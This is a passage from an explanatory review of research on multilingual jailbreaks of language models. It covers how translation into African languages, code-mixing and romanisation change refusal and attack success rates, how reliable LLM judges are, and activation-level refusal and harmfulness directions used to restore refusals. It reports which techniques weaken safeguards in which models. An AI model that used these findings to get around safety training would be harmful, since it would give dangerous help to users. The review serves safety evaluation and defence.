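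GPT-4.1 judged every answer and gave it one of three labels. "Jailbroken" means the answer provided the harmful help, "refused" means it explicitly declined, and "deflected" covers everything else. The table shows results for prompts sent without added tricks, first in English and then averaged over six of the African languages, leaving out Xhosa.

| Model | ASR (%) | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) |
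|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 → 17.2 | 78.1 → 62.7 | 6.1 → 20.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 → 2.4 | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 → 11.6 | 78.7 → 78.1 | 3.4 → 10.3 |

On average, refusals fell by 15.4 points, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4. Deflections account for the other 14 points. The loss of safety would therefore look large in a study that reported only refusals and close to zero in one that reported only attack success rate (ASR).

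The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Opus, Anthropic's larger model, refused about as often in the African languages as in English and gave fewer harmful answers. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model, refused about half as often and gave more than twice as many harmful answers. Grok 4.3 gave fewer harmful answers in the African languages while refusing just as often, so the English reversal also appears in a test that separates refusals from misunderstandings.

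The average ASR also combines prompt sets with different results. Across the nine models for which Akinode and colleagues give separate figures, the average ASR for the directly translated prompts rises from about 6% in English to 15% in the African languages. For the prompts by Nigerian writers, it falls slightly, from 22% to 20%. One possible reason for the difference is that the standard English prompts are public, so developers may have trained against them, which would make the English ASR unusually low. Another is that Akinode and colleagues discarded newly written prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. If they did this filtering in English, it would have raised the English ASR for that set.

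The setting of a prompt can matter more than its language. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the standard prompts and 23% of the versions adapted to African settings, though both sets were in English. The two versions don't ask for exactly the same things, so the change in setting may not explain the whole increase.

### Is deflection a kind of safety?

An off-topic answer is as useless as a refusal to someone making a single harmful request. But if the model deflects because it didn't understand the request, it would probably deflect a harmless one too. Akinode and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless prompts on similar subjects. Haiku deflected 12% of them in English and about 39% in the six African languages, while Opus deflected 16% in English and 28% in the African languages. These failures leave people with legitimate questions without an answer, and they don't show that the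 model can detect harm.

However, a deflection doesn't always mean that the model failed to understand the prompt. The judge's definition includes incomplete and evasive answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of harmful prompts in English, which it understands well. Some of its deflections in Yoruba may also be evasions, so the increase from English is a better indicator of incomprehension than the total.

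Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured comprehension more directly in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that the model could open with a retrieval tool. The pages contained material that would help with the request, so harmful answers were common even in English. In a separate test without the tool, the models had to summarise each request in English.

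Four small open models correctly summarised 99.2% of the English requests, but between 10% and 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. After opening the page, they gave fewer harmful answers in those languages, 52.7% compared with 64.3% in English. Refusals stayed near 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from about 8% to 22%.

Nawal and colleagues then divided the requests by whether the model had understood them, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. When the models understood a request, they gave harmful answers 67.9% of the time in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. When they didn't, the rate was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in the lower-resource languages. So the apparent improvement in safety came mainly from requests that the small models couldn't follow. They still often gave harmful answers to those requests, perhaps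 because the page was in English and they could repeat it. The comprehension test and the answers came from separate runs, so the results show only a correlation between comprehension and harmful answers.

As models get better at a language, some deflections can turn into harmful answers, and *TukaBench* has one case of this. On prompts by Nigerian writers, tested in Amharic, deflections fell from 50.2% with Grok 3 to 27.4% with Grok 4.3. Refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%, and harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. The rise in refusals accounts for about three quarters of the 22.8-point drop in deflections, and the rise in harmful answers accounts for the rest.

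Across the six African languages, GPT-5.2 had a deflection rate of 7.6%, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4o, and an ASR of 9.3%, compared with 23.5%. A model can therefore understand more prompts without causing more harm, if it reliably refuses the harmful ones it newly understands. Mixing English words into the prompts also reduced deflection without consistently raising the ASR.

### When the judge is wrong

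A judge's errors can create a gap between languages where none exists. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, c the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{measured unsafe rate} = u \times c + (1-u) \times f$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in every language. In English, the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, so the measured unsafe rate is 9.9%. If the judge also catches 90% in Igbo but wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers, the measured rate is 18%, and the model appears much less safe in Igbo than in English. If the judge instead wrongly flags 1% of the safe Igbo answers but catches only half of the unsafe ones, the measured rate is 5.9%, and the model appears safer in Igbo.

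Akinode and colleagues checked their judge against native speakers. Three speakers of each language labelled five models' answers to the same 50 harmful prompts, and the majority label served as the reference. The table compares the speakers' labels with those of GPT-4.1.

| Language | Judge agrees with people (%) | Jailbroken, by people (%) | Refused, by people (%) | Deflected, by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
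| Swahili | 79.8 | 29.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| Chichewa | 66.1 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 22.0 |
| Yoruba | 60.6 | 34.4 | 26.8 | 38.8 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 51.2 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 63.2 |

Amharic has a lower ASR than Swahili, but people counted only 15.2% of the Amharic answers as refusals, compared with 61.6% of the Swahili answers. The judge was also least reliable in the languages with the most deflections, so it is a poor tool for measuring deflection. Amharic has more text online than several of the other languages, and Akinode and colleagues suspect that the problem is its script, because models split it into many small fragments.

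Human labellers found harmful help in 32.7% of these answers, while the judge's average for the same five models and six languages was about 18% over the full prompt sets. The 50 prompts may have been harder than the rest, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the judge's low rates. Nobody labelled the English answers by hand, so the human labels can't show whether the gap between English and the African languages is larger or smaller than the judge's rates imply.

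Using a newer model as the judge didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.5 agreed with people 69.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 68.2%, compared with 65.1% for GPT-4.1, but both did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. People also disagreed with each other. In Amharic, the three annotators each chose a different label for 14.4% of the answers, so some answers may not have one correct label.

By contrast, GPT-5.2 agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of answers in the Stanford study. Those percentages only measure agreement on whether an answer was safe or unsafe, and high agreement is easier to reach with two categories than with three. The evaluators also relied on Google Translate for most languages other than English, so they may have missed some of the same problems as the judge. The choice of judge still affected the results, with GPT-5.2 rating 6.6% of GPT-4o mini's answers unsafe and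 Claude Sonnet 4.5 rating 9.7% unsafe. This three-point difference is larger than some of the gaps between languages that researchers report.

Refusals seem to be easier to judge than harmful help. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had people check 185 answers and found that two automatic judges agreed with the human checkers more often about refusals than about harmful help. A refusal usually follows a familiar pattern, but recognising harmful help requires deciding whether the information would work.

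Automatic tools can also fail on the most dangerous prompts. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 to check whether their translated prompts had kept their meaning. They had to drop 14 of the 17 prompts about chemical or biological harm, largely because the checker often returned an empty reply, which may have been a refusal. With only three such prompts left, the test provides almost no evidence about that kind of harm.

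Despite these problems, most researchers use a single judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the computational-linguistics literature up to November 2025 and found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 33 used one to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. It found that researchers tend to trust these judges too much and often don't check their judgments against those of people who speak the languages.

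### A small test with weak tools

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, from September 2026, shows how many things can go wrong in one test. It describes the test covered earlier, which anyone can run on a laptop in two hours. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to none of the English prompts and 9.3% of the others, but small open models did both the translating and the judging.

The judge was a small version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, with one billion parameters. In a separate test, *SEALGuard* (2025) found that a Llama Guard model of this size caught only 45% of unsafe English prompts. Judging answers is a different task from screening prompts, but a score of zero from such a judge is weak evidence that every English answer was safe. Errors could also explain the result in the other languages. If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of safe answers in those languages, a model that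 never gave an unsafe answer would score 9%, close to the measured 9.3%.

This kind of judge is also likely to be weaker outside English. In tests on ten African languages, *AfriGuard* (2026) found that guard models recognised harmful text much less accurately in the original language than in English translation. Strong general-purpose models kept much more of their accuracy.

The laptop test included a check for translation errors, which kept only the prompts on which two translation systems broadly agreed. This changed the rate for each language by at most 2.4 points, so random translation errors are a less likely explanation for the gap, although two systems can make the same mistake. There was no similar check on the judge.

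A quarter of the original 100 prompts asked for copyrighted text. During the test, Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Including those prompts would have made English look less safe only because Llama writes better in English, so the note leaves them out.

The Hindi result is also a reason to doubt that missing safety training caused the unsafe answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta supports eight languages, including English and Hindi, and did no safety tuning for use in others. If missing training were the cause, Hindi should have had fewer unsafe answers than Yoruba, which Meta doesn't support, but each had seven out of 75. With so few answers, the test could easily miss a real difference. It could also be measuring translator and judge errors that affect both languages.

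### A gap that doesn't depend on a judge

Nawal and colleagues also have a measure that does not rely on the judge. Before answering, each model had to decide whether to open the linked page, and the software recorded whether it did. They instructed the models to consider whether a request was appropriate and safe before using the tool.

Four commercial models opened the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They opened about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both languages, so the increase was specific to harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest increase, from 21% of harmful requests in English to 77% in Igbo, which fits its poor results in *TukaBench*.

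Poor translation explains little of this increase. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check for preserved meaning, the average increase across all ten models fell from 27.5 points to 23.3. However, the check was automatic, and no native speaker reviewed the translated requests.

Opening a page does no harm in itself, and a model can still refuse after reading it, but the commercial models often didn't refuse. Once they had opened the page, the judge rated 46.5% of their answers to English requests harmful, compared with an average of 60.7% for the four lower-resource languages. These models understood the requests much better than the small models did, so incomprehension is a weaker explanation for their behavior. At least part of their measured gap does seem to be a failure of safety. The four commercial models are no longer the strongest available,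 and *TukaBench* suggests that some newer ones, such as Opus 4.8, have a much smaller gap or none.

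## What changes when a user mixes two languages in one message?

In most tests so far, each prompt is in a single language, but many bilingual people would mix in some English words. Those words might help a model recognise a harmful request and refuse it. They might also help it understand, and then answer, a request it would otherwise deflect. Or the mixture might look so unlike the English examples used in safety training that the model misses the harm.

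Published results conflict. Mixing English with another language raised the average attack success rate (ASR) of three small open models by 21 to 58 percentage points compared with plain English. Another study tested 12 models, most of them larger, using mixed prompts that bilingual speakers had corrected. But for 11 of those models, mixing changed the ASR by less than four points compared with prompts entirely in an African language. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies construct mixed prompts and what they count as a failure.

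### A large rise in three small models

In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) mixed English with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They took the grammar and about 60% of the content from the other language, and the rest of the content from English.

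The study used 814 general prompts, on subjects such as extremism and political corruption, and about 300 local prompts, on sensitive subjects such as caste discrimination in Hindi-speaking regions. GPT-4o was the only judge. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR, %) over the ten languages.

| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
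| Phi (4 billion parameters) | 9.2 | 67.6 | 36.6 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 49.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 84.7 |

The rate of harmful answers had less room to rise on the local prompts, because Llama and Mistral already gave harmful answers to about three quarters of them in English.

In Banerjee and colleagues' results for the general prompts, Phi's largest rise was in German, from 8% to 84%, Mistral's was in Portuguese, from 8% to 77%, and Llama's was in Russian, from 27% to 74%. These figures don't support their suggestion that some of the most dramatic changes came in languages distant from English, such as Arabic, Bengali and Japanese. German, Portuguese and Russian all have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the main cause of the rises.

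The effect may be smaller than measured. GPT-4o judged whether each answer violated norms of cultural respect, safety or neutrality, a much broader test than whether it would help someone do harm. The answers also changed language along with the questions, and in at least some tests the researchers asked for a mixed answer. They don't report results for English questions with mixed answers, so part of the rise could come from making a small model write in two languages.

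The percentages are also odd, because every English rate on the general prompts corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 74, but most of the mixed-language rates don't. For example, 70.0% of 74 is 51.8. The mixed-language rates may be averages over several runs, but Banerjee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Do harm-related words lose their influence?

To explain the rise, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that scores each word in a prompt by how much it contributes to the model's output. They scaled the scores from 0 to 1. In one example, they gave Mistral a question that assumed immigrants cause damage. Mistral avoided answering the English version but accepted the premise when the question mixed Hindi and English. The English word "destruction" scored 0.92, while its Hindi counterpart, *nuksan*, scored 0.33. The score for "immigrants" fell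 from 0.87 to 0.41.

Raw scores are hard to compare between sentences, so the researchers ranked the words in each one and took the inverse of the rank:

$$RI(w;x) = \frac{1}{\text{rank of } w \text{ in } x} \qquad\qquad \Delta RI(w) = RI(w;x) - RI(w';x')$$

Here x is the English prompt, x′ is the mixed one, and w′ is the word in x′ that matches w. The difference ΔRI is the saliency drift. If a word ranks first in influence in the English prompt and its counterpart ranks fourth in the mixed one, the drift is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A fall from tenth to twentieth gives a drift of only 0.05, so the measure mainly reflects changes among the most influential words.

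When the model answered the English prompt safely but the mixed-language version harmfully, harm-related words had much less influence in the mixed version. Their influence fell only a little when both answers were safe or both were harmful. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages makes the model less responsive to words that would otherwise have led it to answer safely.

However, attribution scores depend on the model's answer as well as the prompt. If a model declines a question because the question is prejudiced, the offensive words contribute a lot to that reply. If it accepts the premise and starts listing examples, other words matter more. The offensive words' scores could therefore fall because the answer changed, whatever caused the change. The comparison cases can't rule this out, because their answers stayed safe or stayed harmful.

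A better test is to change particular words and see whether the answers change. Banerjee and colleagues did this with Mistral, translating only the most toxic words and leaving the rest of the question in English. In Bengali, the attack success rate (ASR) was 64% for fully mixed questions, 28% with one toxic word translated and 18% with two, compared with 20% for the English versions. In Spanish, the rates were 76%, 51% and 39%, compared with 19% in English.

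Translating less toxic words gave an average attack success rate of about 64%, not far below the 72% for full mixing. Translating the toxic words did not cause most of the failures, as it should have if the model failed mainly because it didn't recognise harmful words in another language. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves. That is plausible, but it differs from the explanation their attribution scores suggest.

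Translation may also have made some questions milder. In one published example, the Bengali replacement for "psychopaths" just means "mad people". The attack success rate could have fallen partly because the questions had become less offensive.

### Mixing across levels of resources

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested whether the effect of mixing languages depends on how well-resourced a language is. They grouped 18 languages into four tiers, with English and Spanish in the highest and Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní in the lowest. They paired 385 harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar structure, and prepared each prompt as an ordinary translation, a mixed-language version, a romanised version and a translation that had gone through English and back.

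The mixed prompts were mostly English, with a short passage translated word by word. This is the reverse of the IIT Kharagpur design, which inserted English words into another language's grammar. The three models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

With ordinary translation, Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) was about 8% in the best-resourced languages but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. With mixed prompts, ASR varied less across resource tiers and was moderate to high in all of them. In the lowest tier, Llama's ASR for mixed prompts was 85% in Zulu, 82% in Yoruba and 46% in Guaraní. Aya's was 62%, 62% and 42% in the same languages.

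Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever WildGuard did not label the answer a refusal, so these figures aren't rates of harmful answers. They excluded incoherent answers, but their filter checked only each answer's language, length and characters. A fluent reply to a misunderstood question would pass the filter and count as a successful attack.

The difference between not refusing and giving a harmful answer matters most in languages the models barely understand. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that Llama-3.1-8B never refused a Yoruba prompt, yet it gave harmful answers less often than in English. Across the models in that study, the correlation between refusal rate and attack success rate was −0.84 in English but only −0.41 in Yoruba. Llama's 100% non-refusal rate in Yoruba therefore shouldn't be read as a 100% rate of harmful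 answers.

The results suggest that mixing languages can also make a model somewhat safer than it is with full translations, though still much less safe than it is in English. Llama refused none of the fully translated Yoruba prompts but 18% of the mixed ones, and its refusal rate in Zulu rose from 3% to 15%. The mixed prompts kept most of their English text, which probably made them easier to understand.

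### Refusal signals inside the models

Ifebi and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers with which a model represents text as it processes it. They treated each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. From English prompts, they calculated a refusal direction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

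The two averages in the numerator are the mean activations for prompts the model refused and prompts it answered. Dividing by the length of their difference leaves only its direction. The paper then models refusal as a threshold, where the model refuses if a prompt's activation extends far enough in this direction, or $\hat r \cdot h(x) > \tau$. With the paper's threshold of 0.95, a prompt with a value of 1.2 would trigger a refusal and one with a value of 0.6 wouldn't.

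A model might fall below the threshold because its activations don't encode the harm, or because they encode it in a form that contributes little to the refusal direction. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless prompts using only the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, they scored close to chance in the later layers.

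Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each language and the corresponding direction in English. It was 40° to 65° for the best-resourced languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest tier. They conclude that, in languages such as Swahili, the models often represent the harm, but this representation is too poorly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the lowest tier, the representation of harm itself breaks down.

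The probe results support this distinction, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The angles are harder to interpret because two unrelated directions in a space this large are almost always close to 90° apart. An angle of 88° in Yoruba could mean that the model represents harm differently there, or that it hardly represents it at all. Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal in Llama and Aya (correlations of −0.68 and −0.79), but a stronger one in Qwen (+0.53).

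The published probe scores and angles come from ordinary translations, not mixed prompts. Ifebi and colleagues propose that mixing interferes with how a model identifies the language, whether or not it represents the harm well. They leave testing this hypothesis to future work.

### Does romanisation make refusals weaker or stronger?

In the same test, the effect of romanisation depended on a language's usual script. Llama failed to refuse 15% of Hindi prompts in Devanagari and 99% of the romanised versions. Romanising Korean prompts raised Aya's rate from 14% to 98%. These rates again count missing refusals, and the models may have understood little of the text. For example, romanised Chinese without tone marks gives many different words the same spelling.

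The reported rates are puzzling for languages that already use Latin letters. Qwen failed to refuse 90% of ordinary Scottish Gaelic translations and 75% of Yoruba ones, but almost none of the "romanised" versions. Romanising Gaelic should leave it nearly unchanged, so the drop looks more like a fault in the conversion or scoring than a gain in safety.

Qwen's reported rates are also inconsistent. Ifebi and colleagues report a rate of 0% for romanised Yoruba and describe it as 38 points below English, so the English rate should be 38%. But they put romanised Russian 48 points below English, which requires an English rate of at least 48%.

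*IndicJR* appears to show the opposite effect in Hindi and 11 other South Asian languages. Averaged over 12 models, the success rate was 75.5% in native scripts and 41.6% in romanised text. It was 48.8% when native-script and romanised lines alternated, which mixes scripts but not languages. Romanisation reduced success in all 12 languages, most in Urdu and least in Tamil.

But "success" means something different here. The tasks were harmless ones based on Wikipedia text, with manipulative instructions added. The model had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and a decision to comply counted as a success. Any reply that didn't follow the format counted as an abstention, so a model confused by romanised text could have a lower success rate without recognising harm any better. When the researchers removed the required format, the models complied almost every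 time.

Poor comprehension can therefore explain both results. A confused model is less likely to refuse a harmful request, which raises the rate that Ifebi and colleagues report. It is also less likely to complete a harmless task in the required format, which lowers the rate in *IndicJR*. Neither result shows how often romanisation leads a model to give harmful help.

Gupta and colleagues explain why writing in Latin letters could make a message easier or harder for a model to understand. Latin letters can give the model more familiar fragments, and some researchers have used romanised examples to improve performance. But inconsistent spelling can make comprehension worse, and both safety tests included little of it because they romanised the text automatically.

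### Mixed prompts that bilingual speakers corrected

Akinode and colleagues made more natural mixed prompts from the 343 requests by Nigerian writers. A language model mixed English with each of six African languages, and a bilingual speaker then rewrote anything that sounded unnatural.

The ASR was lower for mixed prompts than for prompts entirely in the African languages in eight of the 12 models and higher in the other four. It rose by 24 points in Gemini 3.1 and fell by an average of 1.3 points across the other 11 models, so the average over all 12 was a rise of 0.8 points. Deflections fell in ten of the models, usually by 5 to 11 points.

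The next table adds English figures for five models with comparable results. The African and mixed figures are averages over the six languages, and "not refused" includes harmful answers and deflections.

| Model | Harmful, English (%) | Harmful, African (%) | Harmful, mixed (%) | Not refused, English (%) | Not refused, African (%) | Not refused, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 32.1 | 47.5 | 37.2 |
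| GPT-5.2 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 16.9 | 25.1 | 17.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 28.9 | 44.8 | 36.3 |
| Average | 20.4 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 26.5 | 39.1 | 30.0 |

Mixed prompts look 2.6 points safer than English ones when measured by harmful answers, but 3.5 points less safe when measured by missing refusals. On the second measure, mixed prompts fall between English and the African languages, as they did for Llama in Yoruba and Zulu. The studies by Akinode and Ifebi therefore conflict much less than their headline rates suggest.

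The IIT Kharagpur results are harder to reconcile with these. Their baseline was English, but in the African test, mixing languages did not generally raise the attack success rate above English either. Filtering the African test's requests with GPT-5.2 may have raised the English rate and hidden a small effect of mixing, but it is unlikely to have hidden a 50-point effect.

Another possible explanation is that the tests used different models. Banerjee and colleagues tested three small ones, while most of the 12 in the African test are much larger and several are newer. Age alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 12, differed by only 0.3 points between mixed prompts and prompts in the African languages. Size may matter more, but no study here tests small and large versions of one model on the same mixed prompts.

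The prompts also differ in how natural they are. Banerjee and colleagues generated theirs with a grammatical model of language mixing, while Ifebi and colleagues inserted word-by-word translations into English sentences. Gupta and colleagues note that real speakers follow grammatical rules when they switch languages, and that large synthetic collections often contain unnatural mixtures. A small model might handle these mixtures worse than it handles sentences people would actually write. Researchers could check this by giving the same models both synthetic and speaker-written versions of each request, but none of these studies did.

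The average can be misleading, as Gemini 3.1 shows. With mixed prompts, its deflections fell from 59.9% to 9.0%, while its refusals rose from 37.4% to 64.2% and its harmful answers from 2.7% to 26.8%. One explanation is that the English words made the requests understandable to the model, which answered many it should have refused.

However, comprehension may not be the whole explanation, because this judge counts evasive answers as deflections. Mixing languages also increased deflections by 24 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 points for Qwen 3.5, although it should have made the prompts easier to understand.

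### Mixed speech

Bilingual people also mix languages when they talk, and some models now accept speech directly. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine such models on 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairs of those languages. GPT-4o wrote the mixed versions, replacing 40% to 60% of the words. Native speakers checked the text and the synthetic recordings.

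| Language of the request | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| English and another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |

Mixing another language with English made almost no difference to the rate of harmful answers. Mixing two languages other than English had a larger effect, particularly on some of the safer models. GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.8% for single languages to 16.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 2.7% to 7.9%. The rate for SALMoNN, an open model, fell from 24.8% to 10.7%.

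The comparison probably overstates the effect of mixing, because the single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest rate of harmful answers, while the pairs in the last row exclude it. Comparing those pairs with the average for only French, German, Italian and Spanish would give a smaller rise.

The rise in harmful answers also depends on telling harmful answers from deflections, which people found difficult. When two annotators labelled a sample of 180 answers, 21 of their 24 disagreements were over this distinction. The judge's agreement with them was lowest, at 76.7%, for language pairs without English. The evidence for the fall in refusals is stronger, because the judge and the annotators almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer.

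Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension can't explain the harmful answers. The models complied with 70.9% of matching harmless requests written in one language, but only 55.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English, while deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. If the models had only understood less, they should have given fewer harmful answers, but they gave more.

This is a good argument that incomprehension isn't the whole explanation, but a model could still understand a mixed request well enough to answer it and not well enough to refuse it. A model can also fail when it understands the request. Voxtral, the least safe model tested, gave harmful answers to 46.8% of single-language requests, so its 49.8% rate for language pairs without English mostly reflects how poorly it refuses even without mixing.

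## Why can a refusal learned in English fail to appear in another language?

Suppose a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Yoruba. It may process Yoruba too poorly to detect that the request is harmful. Or it may detect the harm, but too weakly or in the wrong form to trigger a refusal. These failures can look the same in the model's answers, but they need different remedies. In the first case, the model needs to learn more Yoruba. In the second, it already has the information it needs, so a small adjustment might be enough.

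Poor comprehension plausibly explains the failure in small models, which often couldn't follow requests in lower-resource languages when Nawal and colleagues tested them. The larger models in that test could summarise 60% to 95% of those requests, so poor comprehension explains less of their behaviour.

The second explanation only works if a model's estimate of harm is separate from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the two are separate in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded a model's activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the input, the activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse, even when refusing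 was a mistake.

They then tested cause and effect by shifting the model's activations and asking, after a harmless request, whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with harm changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them in the direction associated with refusal could make the model refuse the harmless request, but it generally still answered "No" to the question about harm.

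### A score for harm

To look for the same split between languages, researchers need a way to measure how strongly a model registers harm. They usually start by averaging its activations over a set of harmful prompts ($\mu_H$) and a set of harmless ones ($\mu_N$):

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert} \qquad\qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

The harmfulness direction $v$ is calculated in the same way as the refusal direction earlier, but from harmful and harmless prompts instead of refused and answered ones. A prompt's score $s(x)$ is the projection of its activations $h(x)$ onto $v$. A higher score means the prompt looks more like the harmful examples.

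Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Say the harmless English prompts average (1, 3) and the harmful ones (4, 7). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5, or 7. Suppose also that the model refuses any prompt that scores above 6, and that six prompts in each language score as follows:

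| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Yoruba | 4, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 2 |

In English, the model refuses all three harmful prompts and answers all three harmless ones. In Yoruba, every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, but only one harmful prompt exceeds the threshold of 6, so the model answers the other two. Lowering the Yoruba threshold to 3 would fix this without teaching the model any more Yoruba. In English, a threshold of 3 would make the model refuse the harmless prompt that scores 4, so each language needs its own threshold.

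Researchers measure the separation with the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the AUC is 1 in both languages. If the harmless Yoruba prompt that scores 2 scored 4.5 instead, it would outrank one of the harmful prompts, and the AUC would be 8/9, or about 0.89.

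### Fewer refusals, but still a signal

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found much the same pattern in real models. They tested three small open models in 23 languages, which they sorted by share of Common Crawl, with the usual cutoffs of 1% and 0.1%. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, machine-translated from English.

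| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource (%) | Harmful refused, medium-resource (%) | Harmful refused, low-resource (%) | Harmless refused, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.9 |

Aziz and colleagues calculated one harmfulness direction for each model from the ten high-resource languages combined, then used it to score prompts in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst. In some languages, the AUC was high but the refusal rate was low. As in the invented example, harmful prompts in low-resource languages still tended to score above harmless ones, but their scores had shifted down.

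The researchers then strengthened the signal by adding the direction to the model's activations. This restored many of the missing refusals, and in Qwen they had to add more of the direction for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. They conclude that in many of the failures, the model must have had some information about harm.

That conclusion is sound, but the paper's title is a stronger claim. An AUC of 0.85 means that about one in seven pairs of prompts, with one from each class, is ranked in the wrong order, so no threshold would separate the two classes without errors.

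GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, with instructions to count garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse, so the remaining 56% weren't all harmful answers. People who checked 600 answers agreed with the model on 92.5% of them. Most disagreements were over answers the model had wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably slightly lower.

### Recalibrating the signal

If the main problem is a shifted score, a few examples in each language should be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one. They calibrated it for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Their method doesn't retrain the model. Instead, it strengthens the harmfulness signal while the model writes its answer if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and weakens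 the signal if the classifier labels the prompt harmless.

They compared this with two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which also adjust activations and which they gave the same examples. Their main measure was selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero. These are averages over the three models and six low-resource languages:

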